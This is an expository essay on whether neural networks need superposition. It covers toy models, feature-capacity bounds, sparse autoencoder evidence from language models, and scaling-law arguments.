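# Do neural networks need superposition to be capable?

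## What superposition is, and four meanings of "necessary"

Superposition is a way for a layer of a neural network to store more separate pieces of information than it has dimensions. Because the pieces share those dimensions, later layers read them with some error. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers disagree about how much networks depend on superposition. Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* describes it as "increasingly seen as key to the efficiency of large models". Others regard it as a drawback of making networks narrow, which a different design could avoid.

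### Activations, features and readouts

A neural network passes its input, such as a piece of text, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron responds to the input with a number called its activation. A layer with m neurons has width m and produces a list of m numbers. We can treat this list as a point in an m-dimensional space, called the activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, each layer passes a list of 4,096 numbers to the next.

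The layer stores information about the input as features, which are properties such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a curve". Researchers don't agree on an exact definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that set the terms of the present debate, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They wrote with the third in mind, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

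Most work on superposition assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. Some of the early evidence came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result close to the embedding of "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty. Under this assumption, the activations h are a weighted sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, with one term for each of d features, where f₁ is how strongly the first feature is present in the current input and w₁ is its direction. This is an approximation. For example, some language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points on circles, which a single direction does not describe well.

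Later layers have to recover the values, and so does a researcher who wants to know what the layer holds. A readout is a map that does this. The simplest kind is linear, and measures how far the activations point along the wanted feature's direction. If all the directions are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), this measurement returns the right value. If another feature's direction overlaps slightly with the wanted one, the measurement also picks up a little of that feature, an error called interference. Suppose two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1. When one feature is present at strength 1 and the other is absent, the readout for the absent feature returns 0.1. One error of this size is easy to ignore, but fifty at once may add up to a value that looks like a real feature.

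A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions, but for vastly more that are almost orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues note that for any fixed amount of permitted overlap, the number grows exponentially with m. Storing many features is therefore easy, but it is harder to keep the interference between them from adding up. Feature sparsity helps, meaning that only a few features (k out of d) are active on any one input. Many features of text are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably turn up in fewer than one in a million tokens (words and word fragments).

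*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show why sparsity matters. Red, green and blue are three features, drawn in a plane as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of the three cancel out. A dark red, with a third of the full amount of red and nothing else, therefore lands on the same point as a medium salmon, with the full amount of red and two thirds of the full amounts of green and blue. No readout can tell the two colours apart from that point. If only colours that mix at most two of the three primaries are allowed, each point stands for a single colour, but this rules out colours that need all three, such as salmon and white.

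### Two conditions

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other in the set, and a single readout recovers every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. They measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variation that the readout accounts for. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the feature's average value.

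Without the recovery condition, the definition would be trivial, because anyone can pick 65,536 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. The directions represent features only if the features' values can be recovered.

Taken alone, though, the two conditions also cover two features 80 degrees apart in a plane that had room for a right angle, which nobody would call packing. Other definitions therefore focus on the number of features relative to dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a layer that linearly represents many more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, keeps the two conditions and adds a measure called packing degree, the number of recoverable features per dimension. Packing degree cannot exceed 1 when all the feature directions are orthogonal. The argument over necessity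 concerns layers where it does exceed 1.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is small enough to work out by hand, and Shi and colleagues do so. There are two features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0), independently of the other, with probability p. The layer has one dimension. A shared code gives the first feature the positive direction and the second the negative one, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The readout takes the positive part of h as the value of the first feature and the positive part of −h as the value of the second. Taking the positive part means replacing any negative number with zero. This operation, the ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks, so the readout asks for nothing exotic. With p = 0.05 the possibilities are these:

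| Features present | Probability | h | Values read out | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

The shared code goes wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². It then misses both, so its average error is 2p², or 0.005. The alternative is a dedicated code, which gives the whole dimension to the first feature and drops the second. If the readout always reports the dropped feature as zero, it errs whenever that feature is present, and its average error is p, or 0.05. That is ten times as much. (Reporting the dropped feature's average value instead of zero brings the figure down only to 0.0475.)

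The shared code has a lower error here because it makes mistakes only when features occur together, which is very rare when each feature is rare. For common features, the dedicated code does better. At p = 0.6 its error is 0.6, compared with 0.72 for the shared code. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5.

The choice of readout matters as much as sparsity does. At p = 0.05, the ReLU readout reaches an R² of about 0.95 for each feature. No linear readout exceeds 0.5 at any p, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature and a linear map of a single number cannot separate the two. A researcher who tested this layer with only a linear probe could easily and wrongly conclude that it had hardly stored either feature.

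Prieto and colleagues call this case non-linear superposition and contrast it with linear superposition, where a linear readout is enough because the features are correlated. They trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 words occurred in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" often accompanies "Christmas", and in the trained networks the overlap between the two words' directions helped to reconstruct both. This kind of interference carries information, at least as long as new text shows the same correlations as the training text. The hand-built example leaves out such correlations but is otherwise quite realistic for its size, since Elhage and colleagues found that small trained networks learn the same opposed pairs once features are sparse enough.

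### Why polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

In these examples the directions are known from the start, but in a trained language model nobody knows them. Researchers first see individual neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. Superposition can explain polysemantic neurons, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition.

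Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature has its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes the first neuron's activation 0.71 × (f₁ − f₂) and the second's 0.71 × (f₁ + f₂). Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, and adding the activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives back f₁ exactly. The features don't interfere, so the layer fails the overlap condition. The same thing can happen at any scale. Elhage and colleagues point out that every neuron in a layer may help represent every input while the layer still has no more features than dimensions.

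People expected features to line up with neurons because, in layers that apply a ReLU to each neuron separately, the individual neurons are special directions, and training somewhat favors features that align with them. The vector that runs between the layers of a language model has no such special directions, so the model can represent features equally well in a rotated set of directions there.

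Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. They note that polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with more neurons than they need. The main tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, does not show whether a model uses superposition either. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and it can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The length of the list tells us little about how many features the model has, because whoever trains the autoencoder chooses that length. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, uses 65,536 directions for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, or sixteen per dimension.

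The hypothesis is still plausible. A language model can distinguish far more than 4,096 people, places and topics, and if a single layer represents each with its own direction, the directions have to overlap.

### Four things that "necessary" can mean

Someone who calls superposition necessary may be making any of four claims, and they need quite different evidence.

The most modest meaning is that superposition is necessary at a fixed width. If a layer has m dimensions and the task involves more than m independent features, the network can keep all the features only by letting their directions overlap. This follows from geometry, and both sides accept it. But keeping all the features isn't always best. When features are common, the network may do better by giving each feature it keeps its own dimension. When they are sparse, the gain from superposition can be large. Elhage and colleagues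 write that, with the number of neurons held fixed, superposition helps, "potentially a lot".

However, developers are usually limited by computation and memory rather than width, so one may claim instead that superposition is necessary at a fixed number of parameters or amount of compute. Elhage and colleagues write that "neurons aren't the fundamental constraint: flops are", where flops are elementary arithmetic operations. The distinction makes little difference in an ordinary dense network. If every layer becomes sixteen times wider, the number of weights between two successive layers grows by a factor of 256, so giving every feature its own dimension soon takes too much computation and memory. In other architectures, width and computation are less closely tied. A mixture of experts runs only a few of its many sub-networks on each input, so it can have many more neurons without a matching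 increase in arithmetic. It is far from obvious whether making features share dimensions is still the best use of parameters and compute in such a network.

Shi and colleagues warn that width, parameters, arithmetic and numerical precision are separate resources, and that using less of one may require more of another. A narrow layer of width m may hold d features, but a linear readout for all of them still requires storing m × d numbers.

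A third claim is that superposition is necessary in practice, for networks trained by known methods. This could be true even if the budget claim were false. A network without superposition might perform just as well on the same budget, but gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn, might never find it. The practical claim could also be false even if every successful network had superposition, because training may produce superposition for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. The relevant evidence is how performance changes when superposition is removed. Elhage and colleagues could remove it from their toy models by adding a penalty on activations, but this raised the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). They thought it quite possible to build larger models without superposition, but were uncertain whether those models would perform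 well. Barez and colleagues write that superposition is "not an intrinsically inevitable property" of deep networks, and that it arises because architectures permit it. This addresses whether networks must have superposition, but not how removing it would affect their performance.

Finally, superposition would be necessary in principle if no capable network of any size could do without it. It is not necessary in this sense if a network may have a dimension for every feature. Prieto and colleagues trained networks of different widths to store twelve correlated features. As the width approached twelve, the features' directions became orthogonal, reconstruction approached perfection and the superposition disappeared. Elhage and colleagues give the usual explanation of superposition, suggesting that a network with superposition is a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser network with the same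 features and no interference. If they are right, every capable network with superposition has a larger counterpart, at least in theory, that does the same job without superposition and with less noise. They also prefer to define a feature as something to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. By that definition, features would not have to share neurons in a large enough network.

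A defender of the in-principle claim could reply that the world contains too many features for any network that people could build. That may well be true, but it is a claim about budgets, and it needs support from estimates of how many features there are and the resources each dimension requires. The open dispute is therefore about the budget claim and the practical claim.

Much of the interest in this dispute comes from AI safety. If a network had no superposition and its features lined up with its neurons, a researcher could list all the features by checking each neuron. Elhage and colleagues hope that a complete list would support statements about what a model will never do, for example that no feature connected with deception takes part in certain computations. With superposition, the researcher must first estimate each feature's direction, and cannot cleanly remove even a known direction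 because other features share it. If capable models do not need superposition, developers might build ones whose parts people can read directly, an approach that Barez and colleagues call interpretability-by-design.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggests that very sparse, more interpretable transformers, the usual architecture for language models, may not have to give up performance. Its experiments measured loss at 35 combinations of layer width and activation sparsity, and the fitted curve showed that loss was more sensitive to width than to sparsity. The paper also relies on the fact that mixture-of-experts designs already widen layers by a factor of 8 to 64 without a proportional rise in computation. These results are encouraging, but sparse activations do not guarantee that superposition is absent, and a fitted curve does not show that such a model would be competitive.

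## The argument from capacity: a layer holds more when features share directions

The argument from capacity concerns a network whose width is already fixed. It has three premises:

1. The world contains far more useful features than any layer has dimensions.
2. Only a few of them are active on any one input.
3. Dropping a useful feature costs more than the occasional error from interference.

If these hold, the best network of that width makes features share directions.

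Nobody has proved that useful features are numerous and sparse, but examples make this plausible. Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge or dog's head, and that most tokens of text do not refer to Martin Luther King. A network that couldn't recognize these things would still do worse on the inputs where they appear. Whether that loss outweighs the harm from interference is harder to judge from examples. Researchers have therefore studied the trade-off in small networks, where they can set how many features exist, how rare each one is and how much it matters.

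### What small networks learn to do

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze a list of d numbers into m activations and then rebuild the list. Each number is one feature. It is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, which gives the activations h = Wx. To rebuild the list, it takes a linear readout along each direction, adds an adjustable constant and applies a ReLU:

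x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimizes the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. The loss does not directly reward or penalize overlap, so any sharing arises because it helps reconstruction.

In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

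A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were. Its loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, the extra interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. The ReLU changes the balance. If only one feature is active, any feature whose direction points partly the opposite way gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. A negative b can remove small positive readings as well. As features become sparser, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss, and on those inputs interference costs very little.

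Elhage and colleagues gave a network one dimension for two features. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied how often both features were active. Each trained network kept only the first feature, kept only the second, or stored both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so a slight change in sparsity could change which one was best.

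The all-or-nothing features of the earlier two-feature example show how such boundaries arise. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, and each is present with probability p. Dropping the first costs p on average, and dropping the second costs pI. Storing them in opposite directions loses both whenever both are present, which costs p²(1 + I). Sharing is therefore best when p is below both 1/(1 + I) and I/(1 + I). For equally important features the limit is 0.5, as before. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the limit falls to about 0.09, because sharing now puts a valuable feature at risk for the sake of a minor one. (The features in the trained networks took intermediate values too, so their boundaries lie elsewhere.)

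Several outside researchers reproduced the basic results, including teams at OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out b. His comment on the paper adds that when both features are common and important, the network may give them nearly the same direction and no longer be able to tell them apart.

In larger networks, features settled into small groups with regular shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, because pairs of opposite directions work so well. At other levels of sparsity, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, and the groups did not interfere with one another. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Spectral Superposition* that features in this toy model fall into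 such groups once they use up all the available room. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the exact shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model. It matters more for the capacity argument that, in the same experiments, doubling the network's width only doubled the number of features it learned.

### The fourth-moment threshold

Sparsity makes sharing more attractive, but the quantity that decides the matter can be a slightly different one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They defined the capacity of feature i as

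Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

which is the fraction of a dimension that the feature takes up. It equals 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others and ½ for each member of an opposite pair. Over all features, it adds up to at most m. Training should spend this budget wherever a little more capacity reduces the loss most. If each feature's returns diminish as its capacity grows, it can pay to divide dimensions among several features. If the returns increase, every feature should get a whole dimension or nothing, and superposition never pays.

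To find out which case applies, they analyzed a network that must output a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the second sum again covers pairs of different features. Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of the feature's fourth power, which is large when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The first term penalizes the network for giving features the wrong weight, and the second for interference. A higher kurtosis makes the first term matter more, so interference becomes relatively cheap.

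The threshold is a kurtosis of 3. At or below it, the best network with m dimensions gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. Above it, the most important features still get their own dimensions and the least important get none, but features in a band between them share dimensions. The top of the band is (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the bottom, where κ is the kurtosis. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then equally likely to be +a or −a, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it crosses the threshold when p falls below one third. At p = 0.05 the band covers a 9.5-fold range of importance, and at p = 0.001 a range of about 500-fold.

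Dropping features therefore increases the loss more than interference does only when the features are rare enough and not too unequal in importance. The figure of 3 is specific to this network and loss. When the Redwood team repeated the experiments of Elhage and colleagues with other activation functions, the boundaries between dropping features, having them share directions and giving them their own directions looked quite different.

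### How many directions fit, and how many can be read

The toy networks are tiny, and their loss depends mostly on inputs with one active feature. A language model's layer has thousands of dimensions and must handle many active features at once. Several mathematical results place different limits on what such a layer can do.

Some concern only pairs of directions. Suppose we choose d directions at random, setting every coordinate to 1/√m or −1/√m by the toss of a coin. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard proof that all pairs overlap by less than μ, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

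m ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln d + ln(1/δ)).

The number of dimensions a layer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which is why the number of features it can hold grows exponentially with its dimensions, as mentioned earlier. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem about preserving distances when points are mapped to a space with fewer dimensions, leads to the same conclusion.

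The Welch bound, by contrast, sets a minimum on overlap. Among d directions of length one in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). When d is much larger than m, this is close to 1/√m and hardly depends on d, so a layer that already holds many features can take more with almost no rise in the minimum. The sum of all the squared overlaps also has a minimum, d(d − m)/m, which a network can spread over many pairs or concentrate in a few, as it does with opposite pairs.

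Low overlap between pairs does not ensure that a layer can carry sums of many features, as in the example of the three colours that cancelled out in a plane. A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, is that with suitable directions, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover every list with at most k active features exactly. The decoder has to find, among all the lists that could have produced the activations, the one whose entries have the smallest total size. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, showed that any method based on linear measurements needs at least this order of width if it must also tolerate inputs that are only approximately sparse.

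However, a neural network layer takes weighted sums and applies a simple function to each, rather than running a search. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover all d features to within ε, whichever k are active. They proved that a width of order k² log d is sufficient and that one of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary. So the required width grows almost as the square of k, rather than in proportion to it.

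If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can disturb a readout by at most ε in total. Substituting μ = ε/k into the formula for random directions gives the sufficient width, including its k² factor.

To show that no better design avoids this growth, the proof uses a table with d rows and d columns that lists how strongly each feature's readout responds to each feature's direction. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each readout has to detect its own feature. The table also has rank at most m, because all the information passes through m dimensions. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that any large enough group of features in such a table contains an interfering pair, meaning two features whose off-diagonal entry is not tiny. It then follows from Turán's theorem, a result about how many connections a graph must have, that some readout picks up more than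 ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these errors have the same sign, so an input with exactly those k features active pushes the readout off by more than ε.

The lower bound also covers readouts that only have to detect whether a feature is present, so adding a bias and an activation function does not help much. Reading a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it does not help either. Garg and colleagues show that separate directions allow codes in which the stored directions are nearly parallel to one another and each readout is nearly orthogonal to its own feature's direction, but the required width still grows in the same way.

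These guarantees cover even the most unfortunate combination of active features, and most inputs are not like that. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considered random directions and a set of k active features chosen without regard to them. Each overlap is then as likely to be positive as negative and has a typical size of 1/√m. The errors largely cancel, so k of them add up to about √(k/m) rather than k/√m. As a result, a width of

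m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

keeps every readout within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and this grows only in proportion to k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the ReLU decoder of the toy model, with features that are either present or absent. It can identify almost all random active sets up to a size of order m/log d, but their guarantees for every possible set stop at a size of order √m.

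### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a layer of 4,096 dimensions, like those of Llama 3.1 8B, holds a million features, of which 20 are active at once, each at strength 1.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible value of the worst overlap | √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) | 0.016 |
| Worst overlap among random directions (99% probability) | √(2(2 ln d + ln 100)/m) | below 0.13 |
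| Typical interference on one readout | √(k/m) | 0.07 |
| Width that keeps all errors below 0.5 for a given active set (99% probability) | 8k ln(200d) | about 3,060 |
| Width that keeps all errors below 0.5 for every active set (99% probability) | 8k²(2 ln d + ln 100) | about 103,000 |

On a typical input, an active feature reads close to 1 and an absent one close to 0, with a typical error of 0.07. A threshold at 0.5 is seven times that error from either value, so false alarms are extremely rare even among a million absent features. The layer is also wider than the 3,060 dimensions that Vompa's formula requires. It is far narrower than the 103,000 that would guarantee success on every input (a sufficient width, not the smallest possible one), and some inputs would fail. If the directions are random, then for any absent feature there are 20 others whose overlaps with it add up to about 1.4,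 more than the feature would read if it were present. Such combinations are a tiny fraction of all the possible ones, and training can also keep apart the directions of features that often occur together.

This success depends on the threshold, which removes interference by ignoring everything below 0.5. Shi and colleagues give a bound under which no linear readout of uncorrelated, equally variable features can account for more than m/d of their total variation, which is 0.4 percent in this layer. The share is so low because each feature is present on only one input in 50,000, while the interference is present on every input. The interference has a typical size of 0.07, which is small next to a feature at full strength, but over all inputs it produces far more variation than the feature does.

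The result also depends heavily on k. If 300 features are active instead of 20, the typical interference rises to 0.27, and about 32,000 absent features have readings above 0.5. Simple thresholds then no longer work with random directions, and the layer would need better-chosen directions or a more complex decoder. The number of features active at once therefore matters at least as much as the number that exist, and nobody has measured k directly in a large language model.

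The exponential growth assumes that k stays the same as d increases. If each feature is instead active on a fixed share p of inputs, then k = pd, and more features mean more interference. Elhage and colleagues worked out that the width must then be at least of order dp log(1/p), which is proportional to d, so the number of features can grow at most in proportion to the width. This fits their experiments, in which doubling the width doubled the number of features. A layer can hold far more only if the additional features are increasingly rare. In language they may well be, since there are many more obscure people and places than famous ones, but storing each rarer feature is also less useful.

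### What sharing directions does not save

The number and precision of a layer's activations limit how much information it can hold, and superposition does not raise that limit. In the example, there are about 10¹⁰² ways to choose 20 active features from a million, so it takes about 340 bits to specify which ones are active. The layer's 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, hold 65,536 bits. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that if each of a layer's m activations lies between −R and R and can be read to a precision of δ, the layer has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states. Rearranging the feature directions does not change that number.

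The layer can hold so much information that it could do without feature directions. It could number the features from one to a million and write down the 20 active numbers in binary, which would take only 400 neurons that are either on or off. But a neuron in the next layer could not detect French text by taking a weighted sum, because the number for French might appear in any of the 20 places. Vompa adds that a small error in such a code can turn one feature's number into another's, whereas a small error in a sum of directions changes the readings only slightly. Gradient descent also has trouble learning a code with such abrupt jumps.

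The capacity argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption that a network must store features in a form the next layer can read in one step. Most researchers in this area accept this assumption. Elhage and colleagues expect other kinds of code to be inefficient for neural networks, though they present this as an intuition. If the assumption is wrong, a narrow network could track more features than it has dimensions without superposition in the sense used here.

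Sharing directions does not save parameters in the readout either. A full linear readout has m × d weights, which comes to 4.1 billion here, or about half the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, for a single layer. A real layer has far fewer neurons than a full readout would need, so it cannot respond separately to every feature its input may contain. A layer can therefore store many more features than it can use at once, and computing new features from the stored ones takes further resources.

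The toy experiments compare a shared code with orthogonal codes of the same width, but not with a wider network that uses the same number of parameters or arithmetic operations. So even if all its premises are true, the capacity argument shows only that superposition is necessary at a fixed width.

### Do language models hold more features than dimensions?

The mathematics shows what a layer could hold, and the toy experiments show what small networks learn when given more features than they have dimensions, but neither shows that a trained language model has more features than dimensions. The best-known evidence for that comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. The autoencoders had dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, called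 latents.

In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the latents were dead, meaning they did not activate once on a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live ones. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the layer's activations. Anthropic has not disclosed the width of the layer, but 12 million is nearly 3,000 times the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

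Some of the latents clearly correspond to something in the model. One responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers artificially strengthened latents like this one, the model's output changed as their descriptions suggested. But the researchers picked the examples they examined most closely for being easy to interpret, so we cannot infer from them how many of the 12 million latents correspond to something as clearly.

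The figure of 12 million is not a reliable count of the model's features. The live count rose with the size of the dictionary, from about 1 million in the smallest to 2.7 million in the next and 12 million in the largest. If it measured a fixed set of features, it should eventually level off, and it had not. Larger dictionaries pick up rarer concepts, which would explain part of the rise, but they can also split one feature of the model into several narrower latents, which would inflate the count.

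More seriously, the latents may not match the model's own features at all. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. So even if a long list of directions reconstructs the activations and has sensible descriptions, that is weak evidence that the model uses those directions.

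The count could also be too low. A feature that occurs less than once in ten million tokens might easily be missing from the sample and look dead. The researchers describe their set of features as incomplete, and it left up to 35 percent of the variation unexplained. Vompa suggests that language models may pack some features too densely for a standard autoencoder to find, because the autoencoder reads each feature with a single weighted sum, while the model can decode it over several steps.

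Even if 99 percent of the live latents were duplicates or artifacts, about 120,000 would remain, still many times the width of Llama 3.1 8B. Large language models therefore probably represent more features than they have dimensions, but the ratio could be ten or ten thousand.

A high ratio also wouldn't prove that directions overlap only because the layer lacks room. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, from features that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week. The capacity argument describes only the first kind of overlap. A model might arrange the days in a circle even if it had spare dimensions.

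A more convincing test would have researchers name in advance more properties than the layer has dimensions, then show that a single readout recovers each of them on new text. The properties would also have to be largely independent, because otherwise anyone could lengthen the list at will by adding combinations of properties already on it. For example, a layer that stores "in French" and "in Spanish" automatically provides "in French or Spanish" as the sum of the two.

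## The argument from scaling laws: strong superposition and falling loss

A neural scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as its size, training data or compute grows. The fall usually follows a power law, so each doubling of model size removes the same fraction of the loss that a larger model could still avoid.

According to the argument from scaling laws, networks whose features share directions gain more from extra width than networks that drop their rarer features, and this helps explain why larger language models keep improving. The capacity argument, by contrast, compares codes at a single width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) worked out the scaling argument in a toy model and compared its predictions with existing language models.

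### Turning superposition up and down

The toy model is the network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses d feature values into m activations and reconstructs them with a ReLU readout. Every feature counts equally in the loss, but some occur far more often than others. In the main case, the i-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 1, the second feature occurs half as often as the first and the tenth occurs a tenth as often, roughly as words do in ordinary text. A larger α makes the rare features rarer.

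Liu and colleagues used weight decay to change the amount of superposition while keeping the data and the width the same. Weight decay is a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a feature keeps its direction only if storing it reduces the loss enough to make up for the shrinking. Storing a rare feature reduces the loss very little. Under strong decay, the directions of rare features therefore shrink to almost nothing, and the common features that remain barely overlap, which is called weak superposition. Reversing the sign of the decay makes weights grow instead, which pushes every direction toward length one. The network then stores even the rarest features, and because there are more features than dimensions, their directions overlap, which is called strong superposition.

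### Two exponents

Suppose that under weak superposition the network stores the m most frequent features perfectly and drops the rest. Each dropped feature adds to the loss whenever it occurs, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If there are many more features than dimensions and α is greater than 1, that total is roughly

Σ 1/i^α (over all i > m) ≈ 1/((α − 1) m^(α−1)).

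The loss is therefore inversely proportional to the width raised to the power α − 1. This power law comes entirely from the data. If feature frequencies fell exponentially, the loss would too.

Under strong superposition the network represents almost every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along one of them, the overlap between the vectors is a single coordinate of the second. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/m. With k features active, the squared interference on a readout is of order k/m. Choosing the directions carefully cannot reduce this much, because the Welch bound is also about 1/m per pair when the number of features d is much larger than the width m. Doubling the width therefore halves the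 squared interference. The ReLU and the bias remove part of the error, but the rest still falls roughly as 1/m.

This reasoning depends little on feature frequencies, so the strong regime gives much the same exponent for many kinds of data. The exponent does change when frequencies fall steeply. Liu and colleagues summarize their trained networks with the empirical rule that the strong-regime exponent is max{1, 2(α − 1)}, so it starts to rise once α passes 1.5. A rough argument leads to the same formula. If a network of width m can represent about m² features well and fails on the rest, the total frequency of the rest falls as m^(−2(α − 1)).

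The table gives the effect of doubling the width for three values of α.

| α | Exponent, weak regime | Fall in loss | Exponent, strong regime | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 13% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 75% |

At α = 1.2, a network in the weak regime would have to become 32 times wider to halve its loss, which a network in the strong regime achieves with a single doubling. (The 13 percent assumes a practically endless list of features. With a million features and a width that goes from 4,096 to 8,192, the weak-regime loss falls by about 19 percent, because the list of dropped features runs out sooner.)

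### When a network stops dropping features

An exponent measures how fast the loss falls but not how high it is, so a better exponent does not by itself mean that the shared code has a lower loss at any particular width. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the loss itself and let training determine which features to keep. One of their examples has 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 are active on average.

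In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although all were equally frequent and important. The network represented one group with long vectors and dropped the other, giving its features vectors of almost zero length. Even then, it always represented more features than it had dimensions. As the width m increased, the dropped group shrank and then disappeared at a critical width of order k log(d/k), the same order that compressed sensing requires. The loss depended only weakly on m below this width and fell approximately as 1/m above it.

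The critical width marks the point where storing a feature becomes cheaper than dropping it. With the feature values used in these experiments, dropping a feature costs about (4/3)k/d on average. When the network represents everything and is well above the critical width, each feature costs about

(2/3)(k²/(md)) ln(d/k).

In the example, at a width of 1,000, representing a feature in superposition adds about 13 percent as much loss as dropping it. A dedicated code of that width would have to drop 9,000 of the 10,000 features, and its loss would be nearly seven times as high.

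Guo and colleagues also extend the earlier two-feature example to a layer of any width, where each feature is active with small probability p. If the network stores a dropped feature opposite one that has its own dimension, it gains an amount of order p and loses only an amount of order p², so a dedicated code that drops features is never the best choice here.

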